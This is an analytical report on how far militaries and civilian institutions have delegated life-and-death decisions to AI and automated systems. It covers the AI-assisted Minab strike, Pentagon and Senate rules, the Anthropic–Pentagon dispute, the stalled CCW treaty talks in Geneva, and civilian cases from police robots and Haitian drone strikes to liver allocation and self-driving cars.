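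This defence did not satisfy outside critics of the Minab strike. The UN mission cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that it exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The defence also did not identify anyone who would answer for the decision. If a person made the final call, that person or a commander is responsible, but *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike by September.

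After the failure, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using software to look for outdated intelligence may well be sensible, but it means the military came to rely on AI for more of the process after a disaster that its own investigators reportedly blamed in part on overreliance on AI. By contrast, the US Army restricted automatic fire after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. If acceptance fell when a system failed, we would expect Central Command to have pulled back more.

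Armed forces could test whether their officers' approval is a real check on the targets AI proposes. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans. An army could likewise insert files it knows to be wrong into the list of proposed targets, with safeguards to prevent a strike, and count how many the officers reject. Human approval would be a reasonable assurance if officers caught 90 out of 100, but little more than a signature if they caught five.

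## Whether written rules have followed battlefield practice

American commanders defended their use of AI in Iran by saying that people made the final targeting decisions. But the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each target. The directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who examines one truck and orders a strike on it meets that standard, but so might a commander who authorises a weapon to attack any military truck on a road for the next hour.

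### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The directive requires senior officials to review and approve a new autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it, but it does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. The officials check, among other things, that the tests were realistic and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or ask for instructions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

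The directive does not require this review for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects rather than people. One example is Phalanx, which the Navy had used for about thirty years by 2012. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

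The directive is a clear case of a written rule following practice. The armed forces already relied on automatic defences such as Phalanx, and the directive allowed them to keep doing so. It also allowed them to field autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but only after the senior review.

Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition. There is a case for leaving it open, because a ship's crew facing a missile cannot deliberate as long as a planner choosing a building to strike. But the vagueness also lets officials call almost any arrangement appropriate once the armed forces have got used to it, and Bode expects them to do so.

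### What changed in Washington in 2026

On 8 June, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The bill would write limits on autonomous weapons into law while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

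The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies some of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it failed. They would need adequate data to monitor it, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Collecting such reports earlier might have put pressure on the Army to fix Patriot before the shootdowns of 2003.

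A strict reading of the requirement for a way to intervene could rule out a drone that continues its mission after jamming cuts its link. The Pentagon might answer that a timer that ends the mission is enough. The draft does not appear to set a minimum time for reviewing a target, so an officer who spent twenty seconds on each name could still count as exercising "appropriate" judgement.

The draft is firmer about nuclear weapons and would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft would not do so.

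Enforcement would depend partly on the Pentagon's testing office, which would check that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The same year, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If the bill passed and the cut went ahead, the office would have fewer staff to apply a stricter written standard.

Even so, the committee's text would be harder to undo than the directive. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive, much as successive presidents rewrote the limits on drone strikes, but only Congress can change a statute. The text also had support from both parties, since it largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority agreed to include it in the draft.

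Lawyers disagreed about what the rules should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the existing definitions instead of replacing them, whereas DiNapoli would drop "in the loop" and related terms altogether. The dispute matters because a weapon classed as semi-autonomous avoids the senior review. A drone that follows a truck its pilot has picked out is fairly clearly semi-autonomous, but one that proposes a truck as a target and then attacks unless someone objects within three seconds is harder to classify.

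On 30 September, before these questions were settled, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, describes as the military's twelfth combatant command. Hegseth compared cheap drones to the longbows with which an outnumbered English army beat the French at Agincourt. The lesson is based on results. A cheap new weapon defeated an expensive old one, so an army should buy the new one in large numbers.

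Vincent (2026) obtained a Pentagon memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise the command's creation. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate the powers already available.

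The command is weaker evidence of delegation to AI than its name suggests. Its mission covers uncrewed systems in general, including drones that a pilot flies all the way to the target, so it could grow very large without delegating a single lethal decision. However, its budget and its members' careers do depend on more uncrewed weapons.

### Anthropic's refusal

One supplier, Anthropic, also tried to set limits. Its terms barred the Pentagon from using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

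Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracies, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might become necessary too. His objection was that current models were not reliable enough. His position is close to the view that acceptance follows results, and he cited a battlefield precedent with approval. The Pentagon replied that it did not want AI weapons without human involvement, but that a company should not decide what the military may lawfully do.

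President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The Pentagon brought in other suppliers. A company's terms can restrain an army only if the army has no other supplier, or if competing suppliers insist on the same terms.

On autonomous weapons, both sides said they wanted people involved for now, so they were closer than their quarrel made them appear. They disagreed about who should write the rule, and the government said existing law and its own directive were enough. The United States has taken much the same position abroad.

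### Where Russia, China and Belgium stand

Russia argues that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that Russia also cited an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States and Russia both prefer voluntary guidelines to a treaty.

China supports a ban in principle but has defined the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 paper to the CCW, it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed what people expect. Phalanx would not meet this definition, because its crew can stop it. The drones in the reported test near Bakhmut might not meet it either, since nobody has claimed that they learned.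 China could probably sign such a ban without giving up any weapon that an army is known to have used.

Belgium, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, within one year. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the plan allowed twenty-five days of talks in 2027 and did not specify any prohibitions. Turkey, a NATO member like Belgium, opposes a binding instrument.

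### Thirteen years of talks

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal group of government experts. In 2023 they gave the group its first three-year mandate, to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. Diplomats could therefore work on the content of rules while disagreeing about whether the rules would be binding.

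The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it did not reflect all the progress states had made.

The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, has also taken up autonomous weapons. Its disarmament committee, in which every member state can vote, has passed a resolution on them each autumn since 2023.

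| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report from the UN secretary-general |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the experts' text, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The number of supporters hardly changed during three years in which autonomous weapons and AI targeting became much more visible. But the requests became more demanding, so the steady vote suggests that support grew modestly. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the opponents in 2026 as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution. India voted against that resolution but did not vote against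 in 2026.

Counts of support differ so much because an "instrument" can be voluntary, so a state can vote for one without voting for a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted just over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Halfway through the November conference, it published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as including states merely "open to" negotiating one. The campaign's figure of 130 covers treaty supporters worldwide, including countries outside the CCW.

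### How the text weakened in Geneva

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what the experts should do next. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed thirty days of talks over two years to negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

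Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the talks in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. After that, the wording under discussion began to weaken.

| When | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
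| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly restating existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then a partly binding instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

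Each change removed a different commitment. "Protocol" specified the legal form, whereas "instrument" could also mean a voluntary document. Without "prohibitions and restrictions", the document no longer had to forbid anything. Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" meant that governments no longer had to bargain over a final text or promise to conclude one. Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" and "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the meeting ended just before five in the morning.

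The experts now have until 2028 to produce the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for a treaty, sees the outcome as a victory for Russia and the United States. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward". The new mandate does go further than the old one, since the parties asked for elements of an instrument in 2023 and for the instrument itself in 2026. But they dropped almost everything except the date from the proposal they were considering a week earlier.

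### Whether delegates cited the battlefield

If battlefield precedents shaped these rules, we would expect delegates to have cited them to argue that rules were urgent or unnecessary, or to protect weapons already in service.

Campaigners cited battlefield use of these weapons as a reason for rules. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said that armed forces were already deploying the technology and that delay put civilians at risk. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, said the weapons "enable atrocities". The evidence about governments is weaker. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that more than 100 countries pointed to weapons in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but the short news item does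 not identify those countries. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, but that argument would apply even if nobody had yet fired such a weapon.

Opponents do not seem to have argued that successful use made rules unnecessary. The reported American and Russian arguments were about the adequacy of existing law and the merits of voluntary standards. Russia's appeal to defence interests comes closest to an argument from military need, but it does not depend on any particular battle. Russia's head of delegation reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. But delegates did much of the bargaining in private, where they may have been more candid.

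The argument about existing weapons took place mainly in September, when the expert group was settling its definition. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system is "capable of" doing. Some delegations had wanted it to depend on what a system was designed for or on its main function, but the group did not adopt their proposals.

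Because the definition tests capability rather than purpose, it appears to cover the Phalanx air-defence system in automatic mode, when it can identify, select and attack a target by itself. Under a test of purpose, a government could have argued that Phalanx falls outside the definition because it exists to protect a ship. The United States exempts the same weapon from its senior review.

The chair also explained that a weapon can fall outside the definition if officers identify a particular column of trucks and send the weapon to attack it. If they instead send it to attack trucks in general, and it selects which objects on the road to strike as trucks, it remains within the definition. Without this distinction, any commander could claim to have chosen the targets by naming a category.

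The September definition partly addresses Bode and Watts's complaint that diplomats overlooked existing systems. But it is only a working description, and meeting it has no consequences for a system until governments attach rules to the definition.

Turkey, whose companies make the Kargu-2 and the TB2, tried to limit those consequences. Before the group adopted its report, the Turkish delegate stated for the record that references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase of an attack. The delegate said that weapons could still perform autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within limits a person had authorised beforehand, and that the report should not affect legitimate research and industry.

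This comes closer than any other public statement in the talks to asking for an exemption for current practice, although Turkey's request covered all autonomous functions and mentioned no battle. Turkey was ready to accept a text containing "must" because it read each "must" as a duty it already had, which shows how governments can agree on words and keep their existing arrangements.

### How much the consensus rule explains

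Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. Three weeks before the conference, 163 of the 177 countries that voted or abstained in the General Assembly committee (92 per cent) supported negotiations. Schialer's plan for a protocol would probably have passed in Geneva under majority voting. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of whether most governments have become more tolerant of autonomous weapons, since the result would have been much the same if their opposition had grown, held steady or slightly weakened.

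The consensus rule does not fully explain the lack of a treaty, because the parties banned blinding lasers in 1995 and agreed a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003 under the same rule. A veto stops a treaty only when a government uses it, so battlefield experience might still matter if it made Russia or the United States more determined to object.

Russia's use of the autonomous drones that investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia cannot have started its opposition, because it had voted no well before then, in 2023. It was already fighting in Ukraine, though, and may have expected to want such weapons. The American case is harder to judge. The United States voted yes in 2023 and no in 2026. Between the two votes, it used AI to choose targets in Iran, but it also elected a president whose administration has objected to international regulation of AI in general. The change of administration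 alone could explain the switch.

Because decisions require consensus, a government that privately wants autonomous weapons can also vote for negotiations, get credit for it, and rely on Russia to block the talks. The majority's votes are therefore an uncertain measure of its conviction, as the blocked text is of any decline.

Supporters could test that conviction by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines in 1997. If the United States, Russia and Israel refused to join, the treaty would not bind the countries that most want these weapons, but it would bind its members, several of which now buy drones from Turkey or share targeting software with the United States. Nobody has yet asked the 98 to sign on those terms, so it is unknown how many would.

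## Whether military precedents spread to civilian life-and-death decisions

The treaty that diplomats failed to agree on in Geneva would have covered weapons of war. Domestic law governs a police chief who sends an armed robot after a gunman, or a hospital that lets software rank patients for its last bed. Battlefield use could plausibly influence these civilian decisions through four channels, each of which would leave a different kind of evidence.

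| Channel | How a military precedent would travel | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and vendors | Civilian bodies acquire systems that armed forces used or paid for | Transfer records and contracts |
| Staff and training | Former soldiers bring their methods with them | Hiring records and manuals |
| Legal argument by analogy | Officials defend a civilian use by pointing to a military one | Policies, court papers and speeches |
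| Public familiarity | People used to machines in war object less to them at home | Opinion that shifts after exposure to a war |

A police force could get its equipment, instructors and legal arguments from the army while its officers still made every decision to use force. Whether a case of militarised policing counts as delegation to AI therefore depends on whether an officer or an AI system made that decision.

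### The robot in Dallas

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, shot and killed five police officers at a protest in Dallas. He then held out in a college building and told negotiators that he had planted bombs. After about two hours, police attached a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot towards him and detonated the explosive. The strategist Peter Singer called it the first lethal use of a robot by police (Halcli and Frazee, 2016, *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say*).

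People made every decision. An operator steered the robot by remote control, and the police chief, David Brown, took responsibility on television. "I approved it," he said, adding that he would do it again in the same circumstances (The Washington Times, 2016).

Soldiers had already done something similar in Iraq, where they strapped land mines to small robots called MARCbots to attack insurgents, Fortune (2016) reported, and the Dallas police had owned at least three surplus military robots since 2014. But the police could probably have carried out the same plan without any Army surplus, so the case is weaker evidence for the equipment channel than it first appears. The Washington Times identified the robot that killed Johnson as a model made by Remotec, and a city document shows that the Dallas police were already seeking to buy a Remotec robot in 2008.

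There is also no sign that the officers were copying soldiers. *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (Dallas Observer, 2023) reports that police said they devised the plan in less than 20 minutes. Arthur Holland Michel, who studied drones at Bard College, told Fortune he had seen nothing to suggest that police departments were planning to use robots this way. One of the officers may still have remembered hearing about Iraq, and a hurried conversation during a siege leaves few records that could rule this out.

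The public defence of the killing relied on police practice. Pete Blair, who ran a police training centre in Texas, compared the operation to a sniper's shot, where the officer is responsible for firing and the commander for giving the order. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers after the kind of review that follows every police shooting there, CBS News reported in *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. Nobody needed a military analogy to justify the killing, because American police were already allowed to kill a person who posed an immediate threat to life.

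Blair expected other departments to follow the example. Seven years later the Dallas Observer concluded that the feared wave of such killings had largely not happened. It cited the price of the robots, between $160,000 and $280,000 in two nearby cities, and how seldom blowing one up is the obvious solution. If acceptance follows results, Brown's decision should have been easy to repeat, because it had worked and was widely praised. A lack of acceptance therefore does not seem to be what held other departments back.

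### Surplus equipment and police violence

The Pentagon gives surplus equipment to police through the 1033 Program. In *Law Enforcement Robots Datasheet*, Gettinger and Holland Michel (2016) found that 280 law enforcement agencies had received 987 military robots. There were 4 transfers in 2010 and 201 in the first months of 2016. The most common model was the MARCbot, which soldiers had armed in Iraq. If police adopted a robot's military use along with the robot, there should have been many cases like the one in Dallas.

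Researchers have also studied the whole programme, which includes rifles and armoured vehicles. Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues argue in *Militarization and police violence* that military equipment changes a department's culture and organisation, so that officers come to use force on problems that have other solutions. One of them wrote in Route Fifty's *Police with Lots of Military Gear Kill Civilians More Often* (2020) that the agencies with the most equipment killed civilians at more than double the rate of those with the least in the year after receiving it. But the study covered only four states, and a department in a violent area might both request more equipment and kill more people.

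The records may be too poor to settle the question. The political scientist Kenneth Lowande examined 3.8 million inventory entries, according to University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). In a typical quarter, more than 15,000 controlled items disappeared from the agencies' inventories, while about 4,000 arrived. Lowande thinks these gaps undermine both studies that found the equipment reduced crime and those that found it made police more violent.

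Lowande found a better test in a 2015 recall, when the Obama administration took military equipment back from several hundred police departments. Afterwards, crime and officer safety were essentially the same in those departments as in similar ones that lost nothing. This is good evidence that police did not need the equipment, but it doesn't settle whether the equipment had made them more violent.

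The Trump administration restored access in 2017, citing two papers that had found a drop in crime. *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* (2021) shows that flawed data made those findings unreliable and that better records give no evidence of a reduction. Tom Clark, an Emory political scientist who worked on the study, called it "a cautionary tale about the importance of oversight" in the university's 2020 summary. The Army had trusted Patriot on similarly poor evidence.

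The finding by Delehanty and colleagues, if correct, concerns how much force officers use. Officers with an armoured truck still choose whom to shoot, so a department could become much more violent without delegating any decisions.

### San Francisco's reversal

California requires police departments to list equipment such as armoured vehicles and grenades, and to get approval from elected officials to use it. Under this law, San Francisco had to decide openly whether police could use robots as potentially deadly weapons, a question Dallas had settled in minutes. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to allow this in extreme circumstances.

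The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) said that the department's robots, acquired between 2010 and 2017, were unarmed and remotely controlled. Police might use one to carry an explosive charge to a violent suspect, but only three senior officers, including the chief, could authorise this. The policy therefore placed the decision higher in the chain of command than the decision to fire a pistol, which any officer can make.

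A week later the board voted unanimously to ban the practice for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reported that demonstrators had gathered outside City Hall with signs such as "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots." Police in neighbouring Oakland, who had wanted robots with shotguns, also backed down and chose pepper spray. Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reported that San Francisco supervisor Gordon Mar switched sides after growing "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities.

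Here the association with war counted against the robots. Opponents warned of further militarisation of the police, according to KQED, while the department defended the policy by pointing to mass violence at home. San Francisco is also a rough test of the familiarity channel. By 2022 Americans had lived with two decades of drone strikes, which most of them approved of, and with a police robot killing that many had praised. That familiarity did not prevent the backlash. San Francisco is very liberal, so its protesters may not represent the country, but its supervisors had just approved the policy by a wide margin.

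The protesters objected to "killer robots", although the policy didn't let robots decide anything. Many people apparently don't distinguish sharply between a remote-controlled machine that kills and one that selects its own target. As long as that remains true, the norm against delegating lethal decisions to machines may also restrain police from using remote-controlled robots to kill.

### Explosive drones in Haiti

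Since 1 March 2025, a task force controlled by Haiti's prime minister has been attacking criminal gangs with small explosive drones. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) describes them as similar to those both armies fly in Ukraine. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera view and steers the drone until it explodes, so a person chooses the target and can turn it away until the last moment.

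Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 deaths in 141 drone operations in Haiti up to 21 January 2026, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* (2026). That is almost nine deaths per operation. In Ukraine a drone of this kind usually kills one person, but Il Post notes that much of the fighting there is over empty ground, whereas Haiti's gangs control crowded neighbourhoods. The strikes have also become more frequent. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports 29 attacks from August to October 2025 and 57 from November to late January.

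It is unclear how many of the dead were bystanders. The Human Rights Watch figures include 43 adult civilians and 17 children, according to a Reuters report in Chronicle.lu (2026). Together they would be about 5 per cent of the total. Gang members and relatives of the dead told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians.

Two of the channels, equipment and staff with a military background, are easy to identify in Haiti, where they arrived together. Haiti's government hired Vectus Global, the company of Erik Prince, a former US Navy SEAL who founded the military contractor Blackwater. The contract covers drones and "experienced fighters", and Vectus sent nearly 200 people under a licence from the US State Department.

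Haiti is the most convincing case of a military precedent spreading to policing. It is hard to imagine the drone campaign there taking this form if the war in Ukraine had not made cheap racing-style drones a standard weapon, although a resemblance is weaker evidence than a planner's own account would be. Only the method of killing carried over, because a person still made the decision to kill. Few police forces also face violence comparable to Haiti's, where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August in a single rural area near the capital.

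Even there, having the technology did not determine how it was used. The UN-authorised Gang Suppression Force operates against the same gangs in the same country, but its spokesperson says it flies only reconnaissance drones. Most American police drones also have nothing to do with lethal force, and their number grew fast without it. *Public Safety Drones, 3rd Edition* (Gettinger, 2020) counted 1,578 American police, fire and emergency agencies believed to have drones, over 500 more than two years earlier.

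Human control has not brought much accountability in Haiti. In Dallas, the police chief took responsibility for the decision on national television. In Haiti, outsiders cannot identify who approved a particular strike, because the task force works outside the national police's normal oversight and its mandate and membership are not public. According to a statement quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), Human Rights Watch considers the strikes apparently unlawful and some of them deliberate extrajudicial killings.

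US attacks on boats that the government says carry drugs are a clearer example of a precedent spreading by legal analogy. The government justifies them with an argument much like the one it made for killing members of al-Qaeda. This precedent moved responsibility for drug smuggling from the police, the Coast Guard and the courts to the armed forces, but there is no evidence that it moved the decision to kill from a person to a machine.

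### Ranking patients for a transplant

Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is probably the best historical example of a battlefield practice that changed civilian life-and-death decisions. Napoleon's surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey became famous for treating the wounded in order of need rather than rank, and civilian emergency departments adopted systematic sorting much later. Triage changed how doctors and nurses chose between patients, but it did not hand the choice to a machine.

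Hospitals came to delegate part of that choice for medical reasons. Since 2002, the order in which adults in the United States are offered a liver has depended mainly on MELD, a score calculated by formula from blood tests. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic developed the formula to predict who would survive a procedure for complications of liver disease. Researchers later found that it also predicted who would soon die without a transplant. A computer applies the allocation rules to rank the candidates for each liver. A surgeon can turn down a liver for a patient but cannot move a favoured patient to the top of the list.

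MELD is a simple formula rather than AI, but it takes over a choice on which lives depend. It did so two decades before anyone reported on Lavender, so targeting software can't have made it easier to accept. Automated air defence came earlier, but the case for MELD rested on how well it predicted deaths and on complaints about the previous system, which gave weight to time on the waiting list and to judgements that doctors could bend in a patient's favour.

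Patients and doctors therefore had a reason to want less human discretion. Critics of autonomous weapons object that the weapons reduce a person to a set of measurements, but treating everyone by the same measurements is much of what makes the transplant system seem fair. Every transplant candidate wants an organ and some have to go without, whereas nobody has to be bombed. A norm about one of these decisions may have very little bearing on the other.

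The rule also changed in response to evidence. The original formula understated how ill many women were because it relied partly on creatinine, which tends to be lower in women's blood. The American transplant network adopted a corrected version in 2023. Doctors could find the error because they knew which patients had died. An army that bombs the people on a list has no comparable record of who was on it by mistake.

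### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have closer links to the armed forces. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held competitions for driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007. At the time, Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team in 2005, later founded Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. Military money helped to create both the technology and the group of engineers who developed it.

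But DARPA's competitions were a military investment, and no army had yet shown on a battlefield that a machine could be trusted with a driver's decisions. Carmakers and regulators have argued about crashes instead. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The state suspended Uber's tests, and the company later stopped developing self-driving cars. In 2023 California suspended the permits of another company, Cruise, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. Waymo kept expanding, and in 2025 its own researchers reported that its cars had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had.

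This is roughly what one would expect if acceptance follows results. Companies lost permission after failures, and the one with the best published record gained passengers. Liability also matters, because a company that replaces the driver becomes the obvious target of a lawsuit and so has a strong incentive to collect evidence that its cars are safe.

After Herzberg's death, prosecutors charged the test driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, but did not charge Uber. Much like the operator of an automatic missile battery, the driver had spent long periods supervising a system that mostly worked and then had a few seconds to react. Any organisation that automates most of a task and leaves a person to catch the failures is likely to blame that person. Similar weaknesses in military and civilian control can therefore arise independently, so they are poor evidence that military precedents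 spread to civilian life.

### What the law requires of civilian systems

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force takes over a military system, however, the Act's duties apply from the point of transfer.

Article 14 requires civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop it. The high-risk list includes emergency patient triage, ambulance dispatch and several police uses. The Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle-safety rules. Article 14 is much more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but neither standard sets how much time the overseer must have.

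These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage. Even without a delay, they would have applied for only four months by now, so they can't explain how European hospitals and police have behaved so far.

One of the Act's outright bans, which have applied since February 2025, forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A police force that scored all of a city's residents on their resemblance to known criminals, and acted on the score alone, would probably break it. Israeli officers said Lavender did something very similar to identify suspected militants. Since 2018, the EU's general data protection law has also given people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes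 alone.

These laws make it harder in Europe to justify civilian uses by analogy with military ones, because legislators deliberately put military uses under different rules. But legislators can rewrite those rules, and by excluding military systems they chose to tolerate uses in defence that they restrict elsewhere.

### Experiments that compare fields

Familiarity with machines in war may make people more tolerant of them elsewhere, but that depends partly on whether they see military and civilian decisions as alike. In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published nine studies of how people feel about machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. Participants disliked machines making these decisions in all four fields, even when the decision turned out well. This aversion was linked to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. It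 weakened when the machine only advised a person, but was hard to remove.

Later experiments support the claim that people start out averse better than the claim that their aversion is hard to overcome. In the 2022 drone experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, a modest advantage in accuracy was enough to overcome most people's initial aversion. That study was not a direct replication. It gave people error rates and made them choose between two drones, which may push them to think about consequences.

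If people object to machines making life-and-death decisions because machines lack minds, as Bigman and Gray suggest, a successful drone campaign should change little, since hitting a target doesn't make a drone seem more capable of feeling. A convincing chatbot might change attitudes much more. People could then become more accepting of AI as weapons, judges and doctors over the same years, and an observer might wrongly attribute the change to the war.

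Attitudes to AI also depend on the field in which it is used. Biały and colleagues found in their review that people tend to favour AI that assists an expert, as in medical diagnosis, and to be warier of AI that replaces judgement or threatens civil liberties. People may trust a diagnostic system partly because they trust the health service that uses it. An army's record would not supply that trust, and someone who distrusts the army might even think worse of a system because the army uses it.

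A newer trial, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), directly compares a military and a civilian decision. Chan and Kurtis planned to survey about 1,500 American adults between 15 and 29 May 2026, with 375 in each of four groups. Their registration predates any results.

| | AI acts without a person | A person authorises or can override each decision |
|---|---|---|
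| Autonomous weapons | 375 people | 375 people |
| AI judges | 375 people | 375 people |

Participants first choose between the current human system and an AI system with no stated difference in results. The researchers then describe the AI system as 1, 5, 10, 20 and finally 30 per cent better, and record when each person switches. They do this separately for performance, for civilian protection or equal treatment, and for cost. People who still refuse at 30 per cent are offered larger improvements, up to 100 per cent. Those who never switch resemble the minority in the drone experiment who were not persuaded by any accuracy figure.

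If people typically accepted an AI judge once it was 10 per cent better but an autonomous weapon only once it was 30 per cent better, they would be holding the weapon to a stricter standard. If that gap disappeared when a person could override each decision, they would be objecting mainly to the absence of a human. The researchers also ask how much of a loss on one measure people would accept for a gain on another, to see whether saving money counts for less than saving civilians.

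At the end of the trial, participants decide what happens to $100 that the researchers have set aside for a group opposing AI in the field they read about, such as Stop Killer Robots for weapons. They can cancel, halve, keep, increase or double the donation. Keeping it earns a bonus of 75 cents, and cancelling or doubling it earns nothing. This is meant to show how strongly people feel, but the researchers will carry out only one participant's choice. With 1,500 participants, doubling the donation has an expected cost of a twentieth of a cent, so people can still express a view at almost no cost.

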